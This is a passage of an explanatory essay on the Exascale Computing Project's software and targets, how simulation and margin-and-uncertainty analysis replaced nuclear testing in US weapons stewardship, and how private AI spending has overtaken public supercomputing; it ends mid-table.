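The first line gives the range of cells, and the third gives the rule for a single cell. The code doesn't specify the order of the cells or which processor handles them. The programmer chooses the type of processor when compiling the program into machine instructions. For a CPU, Kokkos produces an ordinary loop and gives each core a block of cells. For a GPU, it passes the rule to CUDA, HIP or SYCL, and thousands of threads each compute a cell at the same time. Kokkos can also change how the program arranges its data in memory, because CPUs and GPUs read data most efficiently in different orders.

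This works for the heated bar because each new temperature depends only on old ones, so the order of the calculations doesn't matter. In a plasma simulation, though, many particles add electric current to the same cell, and if two threads update it at once, one of the contributions can be lost. On a CPU, WarpX gives each thread a private copy of part of the grid and adds up the copies afterwards. A GPU has too many threads for that, so they all write to one shared grid, using instructions that apply the updates to each cell one at a time. WarpX's programmers wrote most of their loops once, using a part of AMReX that resembles Kokkos, but they kept separate CPU and GPU versions of this step.

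Portable code can also be slower. Fedeli, Huebl and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Frontier in the Design of Laser-Based Electron Accelerators*, cite VPIC, another plasma code, whose developers rewrote it with Kokkos. The new version also runs on GPUs, but it was 25 percent slower than the hand-tuned original on one type of CPU and more than five times slower on another.

ECP let each team choose its own method. Many teams started with a vendor's system or with annotations that tell a compiler which loops to send to the GPU, and later moved to Kokkos, a similar library called RAJA, or a co-design center's software. In May 2024 Diachin reported that 13 application teams were fully running on Aurora and two more were partially running, although they had done most of their exascale work on Frontier's AMD processors. This is good evidence that the approach worked, because Aurora arrived late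 and the teams had little time to rewrite their code.

### The figure of merit

Eleven applications had to become at least 50 times more capable than they were at the start of ECP. Each team defined a figure of merit, a measure of the useful work its program does per unit of time. The gain is

gain = figure of merit on the new machine ÷ baseline figure of merit.

WarpX simulates plasma as a large number of particles moving through a grid of cells that hold the electric and magnetic fields. At every time step the program updates both, and its figure of merit counts these updates:

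figure of merit = (0.1 × cells + 0.9 × particles) ÷ (seconds per step × share of the machine used).

The weights reflect the shares of work that went into cells and particles when the team first measured it. For example, suppose a run has a trillion cells and two trillion particles, takes one second per step and uses 90 percent of the machine. Its figure of merit is (0.1 + 1.8) × 10^12 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.1 × 10^12. Dividing by the share of the machine used estimates what the whole computer would achieve.

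The baseline was the laboratory's older code, Warp, running on Cori. Myers et al. and Fedeli et al. published enough measurements to trace the gain from that baseline to Frontier.

| Code and machine | Date | Figure of merit | Gain over previous row | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp on Cori | March 2019 | 2.2 × 10^10 | | |
| WarpX on Cori | March 2019 | 1.0 × 10^11 | 4.5 | Code |
| WarpX on Summit | June 2019 | 7.8 × 10^11 | 7.8 | Machine |
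| WarpX on Summit | April 2022 | 3.4 × 10^12 | 4.4 | Code |
| WarpX on Frontier | July 2022 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 3.2 | Machine |

The total gain is 1.1 × 10^13 ÷ 2.2 × 10^10 = 500. Code changes on the same machine account for a factor of about 20 (4.5 × 4.4), and changing machines accounts for about 25 (7.8 × 3.2). Huebl, Lehe and colleagues (2023) also credit both hardware and software in *From Compact Plasma Particle Sources to Advanced Accelerators with Modeling at Exascale*.

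This split is approximate. Moving to Summit brought a factor of 7.8 only because the programmers had already written a GPU version, so they deserve some of the credit for that gain. However, part of the later improvement on Summit came from correcting a first version that used the GPUs poorly.

Frontier's GPUs have nearly nine times the theoretical peak speed of Summit's, but WarpX ran only 3.2 times as fast on them. WarpX spends much of its time waiting for data, and Frontier's GPU memory is only about five times as fast as Summit's. In these early tests WarpX used 3.3 percent of Frontier's peak speed, and Fedeli and colleagues thought further tuning might help.

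Most of the software gain came from better engineering, such as packing the data each GPU sends to others in one large operation instead of many small ones, and sorting the particles so that neighbors in space are also neighbors in memory. WarpX's most original new algorithm lets it use an adaptive mesh for the electric and magnetic fields, which is hard because waves tend to reflect off the boundary between coarse and fine cells. In one test this made the simulation between 1.5 and 4 times faster by avoiding unnecessary updates. It hardly affected the figure of merit, which counts updates per second and doesn't account for a reduction in the number of updates needed.

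Sources also disagree about the baseline. The published measurements are from Cori in 2019, but Diachin describes the baseline as a calculation from 2016, and Kothe, Diachin and Hart (2022), in *ECP Update*, name a different computer, Edison. The choice of code affects the gain more than the date does. If the team had used WarpX on Cori as its baseline instead of the older Warp, the gain would have been 110, still more than twice the target.

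### ECP's four targets

The department judged ECP by four key performance parameters, targets it had set in advance. Diachin gives the results for February 2024, and Kothe gives the results at completion.

| Target | Required | February 2024 | At completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with at least a 50-fold gain | 6 of 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Civilian applications that run their challenge problem | 5 of 10 | 7 | 9 |
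| NNSA applications that run their challenge problem | 2 of 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Points for software integration | 34 of 68 | 55 | 63.5 |
| Vendor research milestones | 214 of 267 | 267 | 267 |

The second and third rows belong to the same parameter, which covered applications that needed so much new code that a comparison with 2016 would have meant little. These applications only had to run their challenge problem. The applications in the table total 25, apparently because Sandia's single project had two codes.

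The software points measured whether anyone used the libraries. Mike Heroux, who directed ECP's software work, explains that a product usually had to achieve four "integrations" to score. For each, another program or a computing center had to adopt a significant new feature in a lasting way, and the team had to demonstrate it on an exascale system. A successful product earned half a point, one point or two points, depending on its importance. This measure was sensible because a library can meet all its technical milestones without finding any users.

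ECP required only about half of the applications to succeed. In late 2021, its leaders and the outside experts rated six of the eleven applications in the first row as near certain to reach a 50-fold gain, which was already as many as the project needed. The low requirement made sense for risky research when ECP set it, but by the end it was no longer hard to meet, so the actual results are more impressive than the fact that ECP passed.

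### Who set the targets and who checked them

Each application team proposed its own figure of merit. According to Siegel and colleagues, ECP's managers, outside experts and staff from the computing centers revised these proposals over two years. Each team then wrote a "contract" that specified the simulation it would run and the evidence it would provide. From 2021, an outside expert assigned to each civilian project had to approve its contract and later its result. Before that, ECP's own application managers did the annual reviews. NNSA reviewed its weapons applications separately.

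After the final run, the team sent its evidence to the expert, answered any questions and waited for a federal official to sign. This took between four and thirteen weeks. The expert judged the team's records instead of repeating the run, which would have used a lot of time on Frontier.

ECP also had rules against misleading results. A team that switched to a faster algorithm had to show that the new one was at least as accurate as the old. Gains above 50-fold earned no extra credit, so one very large gain could not make up for several failures. Still, the teams strongly influenced what counted as useful work, and an outsider who saw only the final ratio could not tell whether the measure was good.

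ECP chose the factor of 50 because an exascale machine would be about 50 times as fast as the best computers of 2016. A program could therefore reach the target by using the new hardware as efficiently as it had used the old. Siegel and colleagues still call the target aggressive, because many programs cannot make full use of specialized processors.

The baseline machines ran at 10 to 20 petaFLOP/s, and Frontier reached 1.1 exaFLOP/s in 2022, which is 55 to 110 times faster. The nine gains in Diachin's report range from 70-fold to 3,467-fold, with a median of 334. Better hardware alone could explain the two smallest, 70 and 74. The other seven were all above 270, so better software must have contributed.

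### What a 50-fold gain is worth

A 50-fold gain improves a simulation less than it may seem. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions requires eight times as many cells. In a program that follows waves or fast particles, the time steps usually have to be half as long as well, so the whole calculation costs 16 times as much. If a team uses its entire gain for finer detail, the cells become narrower by a factor of only

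50^(1/4) ≈ 2.7.

WarpX's 500-fold gain would make the cells about 4.7 times narrower. Depending on the problem, this may reveal a process that the old cells were too large to show, or just give a sharper picture of something scientists already understood.

The figure of merit also does not measure whether a simulation is correct or whether anyone needed the answer. A program can update its cells quickly while solving the wrong equations. *The Scientific Impact of the Exascale Computing Project*, an introduction to a journal issue on early results, says the project's success "will ultimately be judged by the scientific and engineering advances that it enabled."

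### Three scientific results

WarpX's best-known result is a design for a small particle accelerator. A laser-plasma accelerator fires an extremely short laser pulse into a gas. The pulse strips electrons from the atoms and pushes them aside, which leaves a bubble with an electric field of about 100 billion volts per meter. Electrons caught in the bubble can reach an energy of a billion electronvolts within centimeters. But each bunch of electrons carries too little charge for some uses, including an experimental cancer treatment that delivers the whole dose in a few seconds or less.

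Fedeli and colleagues proposed placing a solid target behind the gas. The laser turns the solid's surface into a dense plasma that acts as a mirror. As the pulse reflects, it pulls a large bunch of electrons out of the surface, then creates a bubble in the gas that accelerates them. Simulating this requires resolving details of a hundredth of a micrometer over a distance of millimeters, so the adaptive mesh was very useful. The simulations predicted bunches with up to a hundred times the usual charge and an energy spread below 10 percent.

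A French group later tested the idea with a real laser, and the Exascale Computing Project's *Exascale Modeling of Advanced Particle Accelerators with WarpX* reports that the proof-of-concept experiment confirmed the predictions. Adrien Leblanc, who worked on the experiment, also co-wrote the simulation paper, so the test was not independent. It is still much better evidence of scientific value than a figure of merit. The simulation work won the 2022 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. Some of the simulations ran on Summit, so the new software was useful even without an exascale machine.

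Climate models have a similar problem with detail because their cells, traditionally tens of kilometers wide or more, are much larger than most clouds. The models therefore use simplified formulas to estimate the average effect of the clouds in each cell, and these formulas are a major source of uncertainty. ECP's own application, E3SM-MMF, puts a small cloud simulation inside each cell of a global model. A related model, SCREAM, instead covers the whole planet with cells about 3 kilometers wide, narrow enough to represent large storm clouds directly.

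SCREAM ran on Frontier and won a special Gordon Bell Prize for climate modeling in 2023. The Exascale Computing Project's *Foundations to National Progress* lists the prize among ECP's impacts, but the department's climate program also supported the model, so ECP deserves only part of the credit. Even 3-kilometer cells are too large to capture small clouds and droplets, so the model uses formulas to approximate them. Near the end of the project, a team used machine learning to adjust the five to seven most important numbers in those formulas. SCREAM's speed made it possible to study clouds in much more detail, but the prize does not establish that its forecasts are better.

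The fusion-materials work used machine learning more directly. The inner wall of a fusion reactor has to survive intense heat and a stream of particles, and tungsten is a leading candidate. Quantum mechanics can predict the forces between tungsten atoms accurately, but the calculation is too slow for more than a small group of atoms. The team ran many small quantum calculations and used the results to train a model that predicts the forces from the positions of nearby atoms. It then used the model to simulate much larger pieces of material.

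Diachin reports that a fully automated version of this procedure trained models of two tungsten alloys in one day. Such models had previously taken weeks to develop. In a second test, the team simulated tungsten with added zirconium carbide, which is meant to make the metal more durable. In the simulation, which took four days on Frontier, helium from the fusion reaction created pores in the material and canceled out the benefit.

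The work revealed a weakness in one candidate material and showed that researchers could screen others quickly. In a heading, Diachin describes this as machine learning selecting materials for ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, which overstates the results. Still, finding out that a material is likely to fail can save years of experiments. The machine-learning model is highly specialized and predicts only the forces between atoms.

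### E4S and Spack

A scientific program may depend on dozens of libraries, which in turn depend on others, and two of them may need different versions of the same component. Spack, a tool led by Todd Gamblin at Livermore, automatically finds a set of compatible versions and builds them in the right order for a particular computer. It uses recipes, written by developers, that list what each package needs.

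E4S, the Extreme-scale Scientific Software Stack, uses Spack to distribute a collection of packages that developers have tested together. It had more than 120 products in February 2024, with a new release every quarter. Prebuilt copies for common machines made installation about ten times faster. ECP's staff ran more than 10,000 tests of E4S installations at the Energy Department's computing centers. The Defense Department and the weather agency NOAA also use E4S. Companies can use it too, so it may be the part of ECP that has helped the most people outside the laboratories.

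### After the funding ended

Software needs maintenance even if nobody adds features, because the processors and libraries it depends on keep changing. In 2020 the advisory committee ASCAC recommended a permanent program to maintain ECP's shared software, and reported hearing "loud and clear" from researchers who worried about their funding after 2024. It also found that the department had set aside basic research in mathematics and computer science to pay for ECP, so these researchers could not simply return to their old projects.

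The department did not have a coordinated plan in time. Diachin admits that ECP lost key people because of this and that its leaders spent considerable effort limiting the damage. By May 2024, about half of the application teams had secured at least 50 percent of their former funding. The new money came from many different offices, usually for somewhat different work, and the teams had often split up. ECP had trained more than 1,000 researchers to program GPUs, so some of those who left presumably took that skill to companies and universities.

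The shared software did better. The department now funds a group of organizations, the Consortium for the Advancement of Scientific Software, to maintain it. One member, PESO, supports Spack and E4S, according to a 2024 paper by its leaders, *Toward a Cohesive AI and Simulation Software Ecosystem for Scientific Innovation*. They also write that installing a full set of AI software on a supercomputer is still difficult and laborious.

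In January 2025 a group of nuclear physicists described the department's support as a good example for their own field, although it covers only the software that the department considers essential (*White Paper on Software Infrastructure for Advanced Nuclear Physics Computing*, 2025). They also argued that steady maintenance money gives software engineers a more stable career. Kothe was less satisfied in October 2025. He called a software consortium promising but still wanted a single organization to take responsibility for the department's software.

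*Perspectives on Sustainable Computational Science and Engineering* (2026) finds the same weakness in research funding generally. Agencies have programs for creating new software but few for maintaining large packages that scientists already depend on, and ECP did not solve this problem.

WarpX is one of the codes that outlasted the project. *A modern particle-in-cell code for beam-beam simulations of future colliders* (2026) reports simulations of particle beams run with its September 2026 version. The main simulations took a few minutes on four GPUs, so code written for exascale machines is now also useful on a tiny part of a smaller machine. However, WarpX had won a major prize, kept the department's support and had a fusion company, TAE Technologies, among its users, so its survival is weak evidence about the less prominent libraries.

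## How simulation took the place of nuclear tests, and how far it is trusted

ECP's accelerator designers could eventually see their idea tried on a real laser. The weapons laboratories cannot test their most important predictions this way, because those predictions are about nuclear explosions. They rely instead on a series of partial checks. Physicists model each process, and programmers turn the models into a code. The laboratories check the code's arithmetic and compare its results with small experiments and records of old nuclear tests. They then estimate how far a weapon is from failing and how wrong that estimate could be. The three laboratory directors draw on these estimates in their annual assessment of the weapons.

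### Why the old codes had to go

In an article that Larzelere quotes, Randy Christensen of Livermore called the empirical factors in the old codes "knobs" that scientists turned until a simulation better matched a nuclear test.

Someone simulating the heated bar could do the same by adjusting *k* until the program reproduced the temperatures of one bar. The adjusted *k* might also make up for heat lost to the air, which the equation leaves out. The program would still predict another bar of the same kind quite well, but it could go wrong once the bar corroded or somebody replaced it with one made of a different alloy. Aging and replacement parts posed the same risk for the weapons codes.

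Fitting also hid a weakness in the old codes. They simulated each part of a weapon separately and passed the results to the next program, which introduced errors that the scientists corrected with test data. John Immele, a deputy director of Los Alamos, called some of the weapons "the Ferraris of the nuclear-weapons age", and these left little room for such errors.

ASCI's codes were meant to simulate a whole weapon at once. They needed teams of 20 to 30 people, whereas older codes had often had a single main author. The teams reran a set of test problems every night to catch new mistakes.

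But ASCI replaced only part of the fitting with physics. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the laboratories' methods. According to *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the resulting 2008 report, the codes still had four knobs for processes that nobody understood in detail. The reviewers called these the largest gap in the scientific understanding of nuclear explosions.

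### Checking the code, then the physics

Verification means checking that a code solves its equations correctly. For the heated bar, a programmer can work out by hand exactly how certain simple temperature patterns fade, then compare the code's answer. Halving the length of the cells while keeping *k* the same should cut the error to about a quarter. If the error only halves, the program probably contains a mistake. Weapons programmers run the same kind of test on harder problems with known solutions, such as a spherical shock wave. They also compare codes with one another and check that quantities such as total energy stay constant when they should.

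A code can pass all of these tests and still be wrong about a real bar that loses heat to the air. Validation means checking that the equations are right, which requires measurements. It is also more subjective, because someone has to decide whether an experiment is similar enough to the real problem and whether the agreement is good enough.

ASCI's original plan had separate programs for applications, machines, programming tools and outside partners, but none for verification and validation. Its leaders always intended to compare the new codes with old tests, but they had underestimated how much work this would take, and weapons scientists persuaded them to spend more on it. The leaders added the program in 1997, when they rebuilt the budget from zero. Habit may also explain the delay. While the laboratories could still test weapons, a serious mistake in a code was likely to show up in the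 next test, so they had less need for a separate program to find it.

The experiments that replaced nuclear tests each cover a small part of the problem. In one, a metal cylinder hits a rigid surface, and researchers compare its final shape with the simulated one. In larger experiments, powerful X-ray machines photograph an exploding device that produces no nuclear yield. The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments*, the program's own account of its results, describes how the laboratories try to avoid fitting a code to each experiment by simulating a whole collection of experiments with the same settings. If those settings work for all of them, the code is more likely to work for a case nobody has measured.

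Such experiments still reach only a small part of the range of conditions in a nuclear explosion, so the old tests remain essential. But their records are mostly film, chemical samples and traces from oscilloscopes, which display a signal as a line on a screen. Analysts used to work backwards from a trace to what had happened in the weapon. Now they often simulate the explosion, calculate the trace that the sensors, cables and oscilloscope would have produced, and compare it directly with the recorded one. The National Academies (2009) found that this work had exposed errors in the codes and in the original reports of test results.

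### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began expressing their confidence in a common way, which they call quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). They identify the steps a weapon must complete to work, each of which has to reach a minimum value. The margin, *M*, is the difference between the expected value and the minimum. The uncertainty, *U*, is the total possible error in those two values. The National Academies call *M*/*U* the confidence ratio.

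For example, suppose a spring has to shut a safety valve on a water pipe. Engineers estimate that this takes 200 newtons of force, give or take 15, and that a new spring provides 290 newtons, give or take 20. Then

M = 290 − 200 = 90 newtons

U = 15 + 20 = 35 newtons

M/U = 90 ÷ 35 ≈ 2.6.

In the worst case, the spring provides 270 newtons and the valve needs 215, so the valve still closes. This is true whenever the ratio is above 1, as long as the uncertainties are true limits.

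The ratio is most useful for tracking changes over time. If the spring loses 4 newtons a year, the margin falls to 50 newtons after ten years and the ratio to 1.4. The ratio reaches 1 after nearly 14 years, so the engineers know when they have to replace the spring. They could also raise the ratio by measuring the forces more carefully or fitting a stronger spring. But a new type of spring might add uncertainties of its own, as can changes to a warhead.

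The required ratio depends on the consequences of failure. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, the JASON group's review of the method (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), points out that a helicopter engine has to be much more reliable than a car engine.

### When the uncertainty is uncertain

Eardley and colleagues note that *U* is harder to estimate than *M*. Suppose the engineers did not know that grit can make the valve stick, and the true uncertainty is 60 newtons instead of 35.

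| Age of spring | Margin | M/U if U is 35 | M/U if U is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 90 newtons | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 50 newtons | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The ratio now reaches 1 after seven and a half years, so the original plan would leave the spring in place about six years too long. The engineers could not have known this from the original calculation.

"Give or take" can also mean different things. If 35 newtons is one standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution, the ten-year-old valve has about an 8 percent chance of failing; if it is two, the chance is about 0.2 percent. In 2008 the laboratories still had no common rule for which of these *U* should mean. JASON also defined the margin with the uncertainty already subtracted, which lowers every ratio by exactly 1.

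Many real distributions have longer tails than a bell curve, so extreme values are more common. Eardley and colleagues describe a long tail, in everyday terms, as the chance that something is "broken". With long tails, a safe ratio has to be much higher. The laboratories have too few data to measure these distributions for the nuclear parts of a weapon, so they estimate them from simulations and expert judgment. This is partly circular, because they are using the codes to estimate how far they can trust the codes.

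A single ratio also combines two kinds of doubt. Suppose engineers estimate a 90 percent chance that a valve will close. This could mean that one valve in ten has a bad spring. A second valve on the same pipe would then raise the chance of stopping the water to 99 percent. It could also mean that all the valves are identical and there is a 10 percent chance that the engineers are wrong about the metal. In that case, a second valve wouldn't help. The National Academies used a similar example to argue that the laboratories should report the two kinds separately. The distinction matters for a stockpile because a physics error could affect every warhead of the same design.

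Finally, the ratios cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. In 2005 JASON called it critical to identify every possible failure, but three years later the National Academies found that the list was still incomplete.

### The annual assessment

Every year the laboratories report on the condition of each type of weapon. Simulation is a cornerstone of these reports, according to the Department of Energy, but they also draw on inspections of stored weapons, experiments and investigations of defects. Each laboratory director then sends a letter to the Secretary of Energy, and the assessment goes on to the President. In these letters the directors must judge the weapons and state whether they think the country needs to resume nuclear testing in the following year, so they regularly have to consider whether simulation is still good enough.

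Their answer depends on expert judgment as well as computing. In 2008 QMU still had a limited role in the annual review, and the National Academies wanted the laboratories to report *M* and *U* for every step critical to a weapon's performance. The reviewers also concluded that the method relied on the judgment of experienced weapons designers and would for the foreseeable future. If the designers are wrong about which physics matters, a faster computer will not necessarily correct the error.

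### What the program says it delivered

Larzelere lists ASCI's main demonstrations. Its codes simulated the explosion of a weapon's primary in three dimensions in 2000, the secondary (second stage) in 2001 and a complete weapon in 2002. They also simulated a weapon in a crash followed by a fire. After these first attempts, the laboratories still had to make the codes accurate enough for decisions about real weapons.

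Most of those decisions have concerned life extension, in which the laboratories replace aging parts to keep a weapon in service for decades longer. The B61 bomb entered service about 50 years before the Department of Energy's report. The B61-12 program combined nearly all of its versions into one and extended its life by at least 20 years. The department credits Los Alamos codes with making this possible without a nuclear test. The bomb also had to fit the F-35 fighter. Sandia's codes predicted the conditions inside the fighter's bomb bay before the aircraft was available, and later flight tests confirmed the predictions.

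A part in a safety component of the W76-1 warhead kept failing in physical tests, and engineers struggled to design experiments that would explain why. A detailed simulation showed how the part failed and under what conditions. The engineers then used many more simulations and experiments to certify the mechanism.

For the W80-4, a refurbished warhead for a new cruise missile, simulations reduced the number of prototypes engineers had to build. The department says such life-extension work uses a large share of the program's computing time.

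The most worrying aging problem was in the plutonium, which decays radioactively and produces helium that forms tiny bubbles in the metal. In 2006 a JASON study concluded that the plutonium parts could credibly last long enough for extended use. That conclusion rested only partly on simulation, because the study also used years of laboratory measurements.

The strongest of these examples concern parts that engineers can still test, for instance by flying a dummy bomb on an aircraft or repeatedly breaking a safety mechanism in a laboratory. The public has no comparable evidence about the nuclear components. More than 30 years without a test does not show that the simulations are right, because nobody has detonated a weapon to check them. The department also partly credits the "excellent craftsmanship" of the original weapons, which have aged better than many people expected.

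### What outsiders can check

The general method and many of its components are public. Universities working with ASCI wrote unclassified codes for problems such as rocket motors and exploding stars, and other scientists can examine them. But outsiders cannot see the margins of actual weapons, the processes behind the four knobs or the detailed comparisons with nuclear tests.

Even general reviews can be slow to become public. JASON's 2005 report was unclassified, but it was distributed only to the government and its contractors. After a freedom-of-information request and a lengthy review, NNSA released it in full, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties* (2006).

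The public therefore has to rely on reviewers with security clearances. The National Academies' committee could read secret material, but it had to write its report in secure facilities and put some of the evidence in a classified annex. The later review of the test archives was based on a two-and-a-half-day visit to Los Alamos and a shorter visit by three members to Livermore. That is enough time to judge whether a method is sensible and whether the staff apply it carefully, but not to repeat the calculations.

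### Doubts about simulation

In the 1990s some of the strongest doubts came from the laboratories' own directors. They complained about weak computers and worried about giving up the only test of a complete weapon. C. Paul Robinson of Sandia told senators in October 1999, shortly before they rejected the test ban treaty, that giving up testing meant living with uncertainty. QMU is consistent with his view, since it is a way to estimate that uncertainty and decide whether the margin is large enough to live with it.

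The outside reviews were favorable overall but found serious gaps. JASON approved of ASCI's direction in 1996. In 2005 it called QMU "highly promising" but unfinished, and complained that its meaning was still unclear. The National Academies called the method sound and valuable in 2008, but found that the codes left out some physical processes and treated others crudely. Even the best computers weren't powerful enough to run the most detailed physics at a fine enough resolution.

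El Capitan should allow higher-resolution simulations, but they will still be limited by gaps in scientists' understanding of the physics. In 2023 another National Academies committee, which studied computing after exascale, expected the weapons program's computing needs to outgrow all of its planned machines.

Arms-control critics worried that simulation would be good enough to develop new weapons. *End Run*, a 1997 report by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the program would let the laboratories do this despite a test ban. The program's supporters could reply that it was meant to maintain existing weapons, and that no responsible designer would trust a truly new one without a test.

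In the 2000s, NNSA proposed a replacement warhead with larger margins because it feared that repeated repairs would gradually take the old warheads further from the designs it had tested. The National Academies concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without nuclear tests if it was "close" enough to tested designs, but nobody had a good way to measure closeness. Congress refused to fund the warhead for fiscal year 2008.

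The critics were largely right about the program's direction. Thuc Hoang, its director, writes in the foreword to the Department of Energy's report that the program will help develop new weapons that "could be very different from those in the current stockpile". The same tools can maintain an old weapon and help design a new one. But the further a design moves from tested ones, the less evidence the old tests provide about it.

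In spring 2025 Brandon Williams, the nominee to lead NNSA, told the Senate that he would not advise a return to explosive tests. In October President Trump announced he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of having conducted secret nuclear explosive tests. Trump and DiNanno were both talking about what other countries do, and neither argued that simulation had failed, so a return to testing would not necessarily mean that the laboratories had lost confidence in their codes.

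### The record of past tests

Simulation could replace testing only because the United States had already run so many tests. The National Academies count more than 1,000 nuclear tests, over 800 of them underground. By the end, a single test could cost several hundred million dollars, much of it for instruments. The National Academies write that when a code leaves out some physics or models it poorly, only comparison with data can show how much this matters.

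The record has important gaps. The laboratories rarely tested a weapon close to the point of failure, so they have little direct evidence of the minimum values. Early tests are especially useful here because they are more likely to include failures, but their records are less complete. Some designers' notebooks are missing. In 2009 some data were still in individual scientists' safes, and Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how to calculate an explosion's yield from its radioactive debris.

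The people who ran the tests often knew things that nobody had written down, such as why an instrument had given a strange reading. ASCI's ten-year deadline was meant to make use of their knowledge before they retired. Younger scientists have learned a lot by reanalyzing the old measurements, but they cannot replace any that are lost. In 2009 the National Academies saw no sign that the laboratories had a systematic plan for keeping secure copies of them at another site.

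## How private AI spending overtook public computing, and what the Genesis Mission buys

In 2019 the most powerful known computer for AI was Summit, the Department of Energy machine at Oak Ridge on which many of ECP's teams tested their software. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's xAI. Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit at the 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that Summit cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and Colossus about $7 billion.

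The laboratories had influenced chip design because they were important customers. As companies outspent them, they lost much of that influence.

### What a large customer can ask for

Circuits that serve one kind of customer take up silicon that could serve another. Suppose the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic fill 5 percent of a chip. Scientific customers will not buy a chip without them. AI customers do not need them and would pay 5 percent less for a chip that has them, because it has less room for the arithmetic they do need. The chipmaker therefore earns more by including the circuits only if its sales to scientific customers would exceed the 5 percent it loses on AI sales.

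| Science's share of sales | Earned from science | Lost from AI customers | Net effect of including the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $20 | $4.00 | +$16.00 |
| 5 percent | $5 | $4.75 | +$0.25 |
| 1 percent | $1 | $4.95 | −$3.95 |

These numbers are invented, but real chipmakers do face such a threshold. In this example, if the scientists' share is below about 5 percent, the chipmaker does better by dropping the circuits and losing the scientists as customers. At 1 percent, the laboratories would have to pay about five times the normal price to make keeping the circuits worthwhile.

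The chipmaker could also design a separate version for science. If the design costs $500 million and the laboratories buy 50,000 chips, it adds $10,000 to the price of each chip. The government used to pay some of these costs through research contracts like ECP's.

Scientific customers also once had influence because chipmakers could use a famous supercomputer to advertise their products. Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, who have all spent decades in scientific computing, write in *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (2022) that chip vendors no longer see large scientific machines as showcases that will lead to wider sales. They compare Amazon's position with Intel and AMD to Walmart's with Procter & Gamble, since a customer that large has strong bargaining power over prices.

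The largest customers have since begun designing their own chips, including Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. At a 2023 conference, Reed reviewed a series of processors designed for cloud computing and found only one that an outsider could buy, according to HPCwire's *ISC Keynote* (2023). A laboratory can rent time on some of the others, but it cannot install them in its own building or ask for changes.

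### How far the balance has moved

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. Companies owned less than 40 percent of these machines' total computing power in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and the rest had mixed owners.

The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing computers are probably mostly private. The real shift from public to private computing may therefore have been larger than the data show.

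The leading public machines became 1.9 times as powerful each year, while the leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful. In March 2025, El Capitan, the largest public machine in the data, was 22 percent as fast as Colossus. If both trends had continued until December 2026, the best public machine would now be about 12 percent as fast as the best private one.

Little evidence suggests that the government got less computing for its money than companies did. El Capitan cost about $600 million, so a machine of the same type with Colossus's speed would have cost about $2.7 billion, well below Colossus's estimated cost of $7 billion. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, and public buyers often get large discounts. Still, companies lead in computing power mainly because they spend more.

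Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. The owners are often not the users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing they use, and a government can rent too.

By May 2026 the world's AI computing equaled about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus had 200,000 chips of about that speed. El Capitan has about 22 percent of Colossus's computing power, so it equals roughly 44,000 H100s, or 0.2 percent of the world total.

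Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast a combined $720 billion to $740 billion of capital investment in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the figure for five companies at up to $828 billion. The first four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That is about $2.3 billion a day, though some of it is for things other than AI. ECP and its three exascale machines cost at least $3.5 billion over eight years, which the four companies now spend in about a day and a half.

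### Why a Top500 rank says little about AI

A supercomputer's ranking depends heavily on the type of arithmetic tested. LineShine, the Chinese computer that leads the Top500, ranks only fourth on a version of Linpack that allows less precise numbers, with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, according to Frontier Enterprise. Frontier, which is much slower on the standard test, scored 10.2 exaFLOP/s on this version in 2024. LineShine uses only CPUs and has no special hardware for low-precision arithmetic. Experts told Reuters that leading the Top500 did not make it the world's fastest computer for AI, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported.

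The list also leaves out most company machines, because owners must submit their own results and companies usually don't. According to TOP500, the November 2026 edition had only 27 new systems, by far the fewest in its history. Computing was undergoing its largest expansion ever at the time, so the list now misses most of what is being built.

Simulation and AI need different precision because they respond differently to rounding. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, and a 16-bit number holds about three. Suppose part of the heated metal bar is at 300 kelvin and should warm by 0.001 kelvin at each time step. The most common 16-bit format can represent 300 and 300.25, but nothing in between. At each step, the computer adds 0.001 and rounds the result back to 300, so that part of the bar never warms up. Near 300, neighboring 64-bit numbers are less than a ten-trillionth of a kelvin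 apart.

A neural network tolerates rounding much better because its output combines a very large number of approximate values. Their errors partly cancel, and no single value has to be exact.

### The dispute over 64-bit arithmetic

Reed, Gannon and Dongarra warned in 2022 that scientific computing was losing its influence over future chips, and they repeated the warning more strongly in February 2026. In *HPC In An AI World*, Reed (2026) calls scientists "an accidental passenger" in the development of high-end chips. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, 2026), the longer paper, compares three generations of Nvidia hardware.

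| Peak speed per chip | Hopper H200 | Blackwell B200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year given for the generation | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
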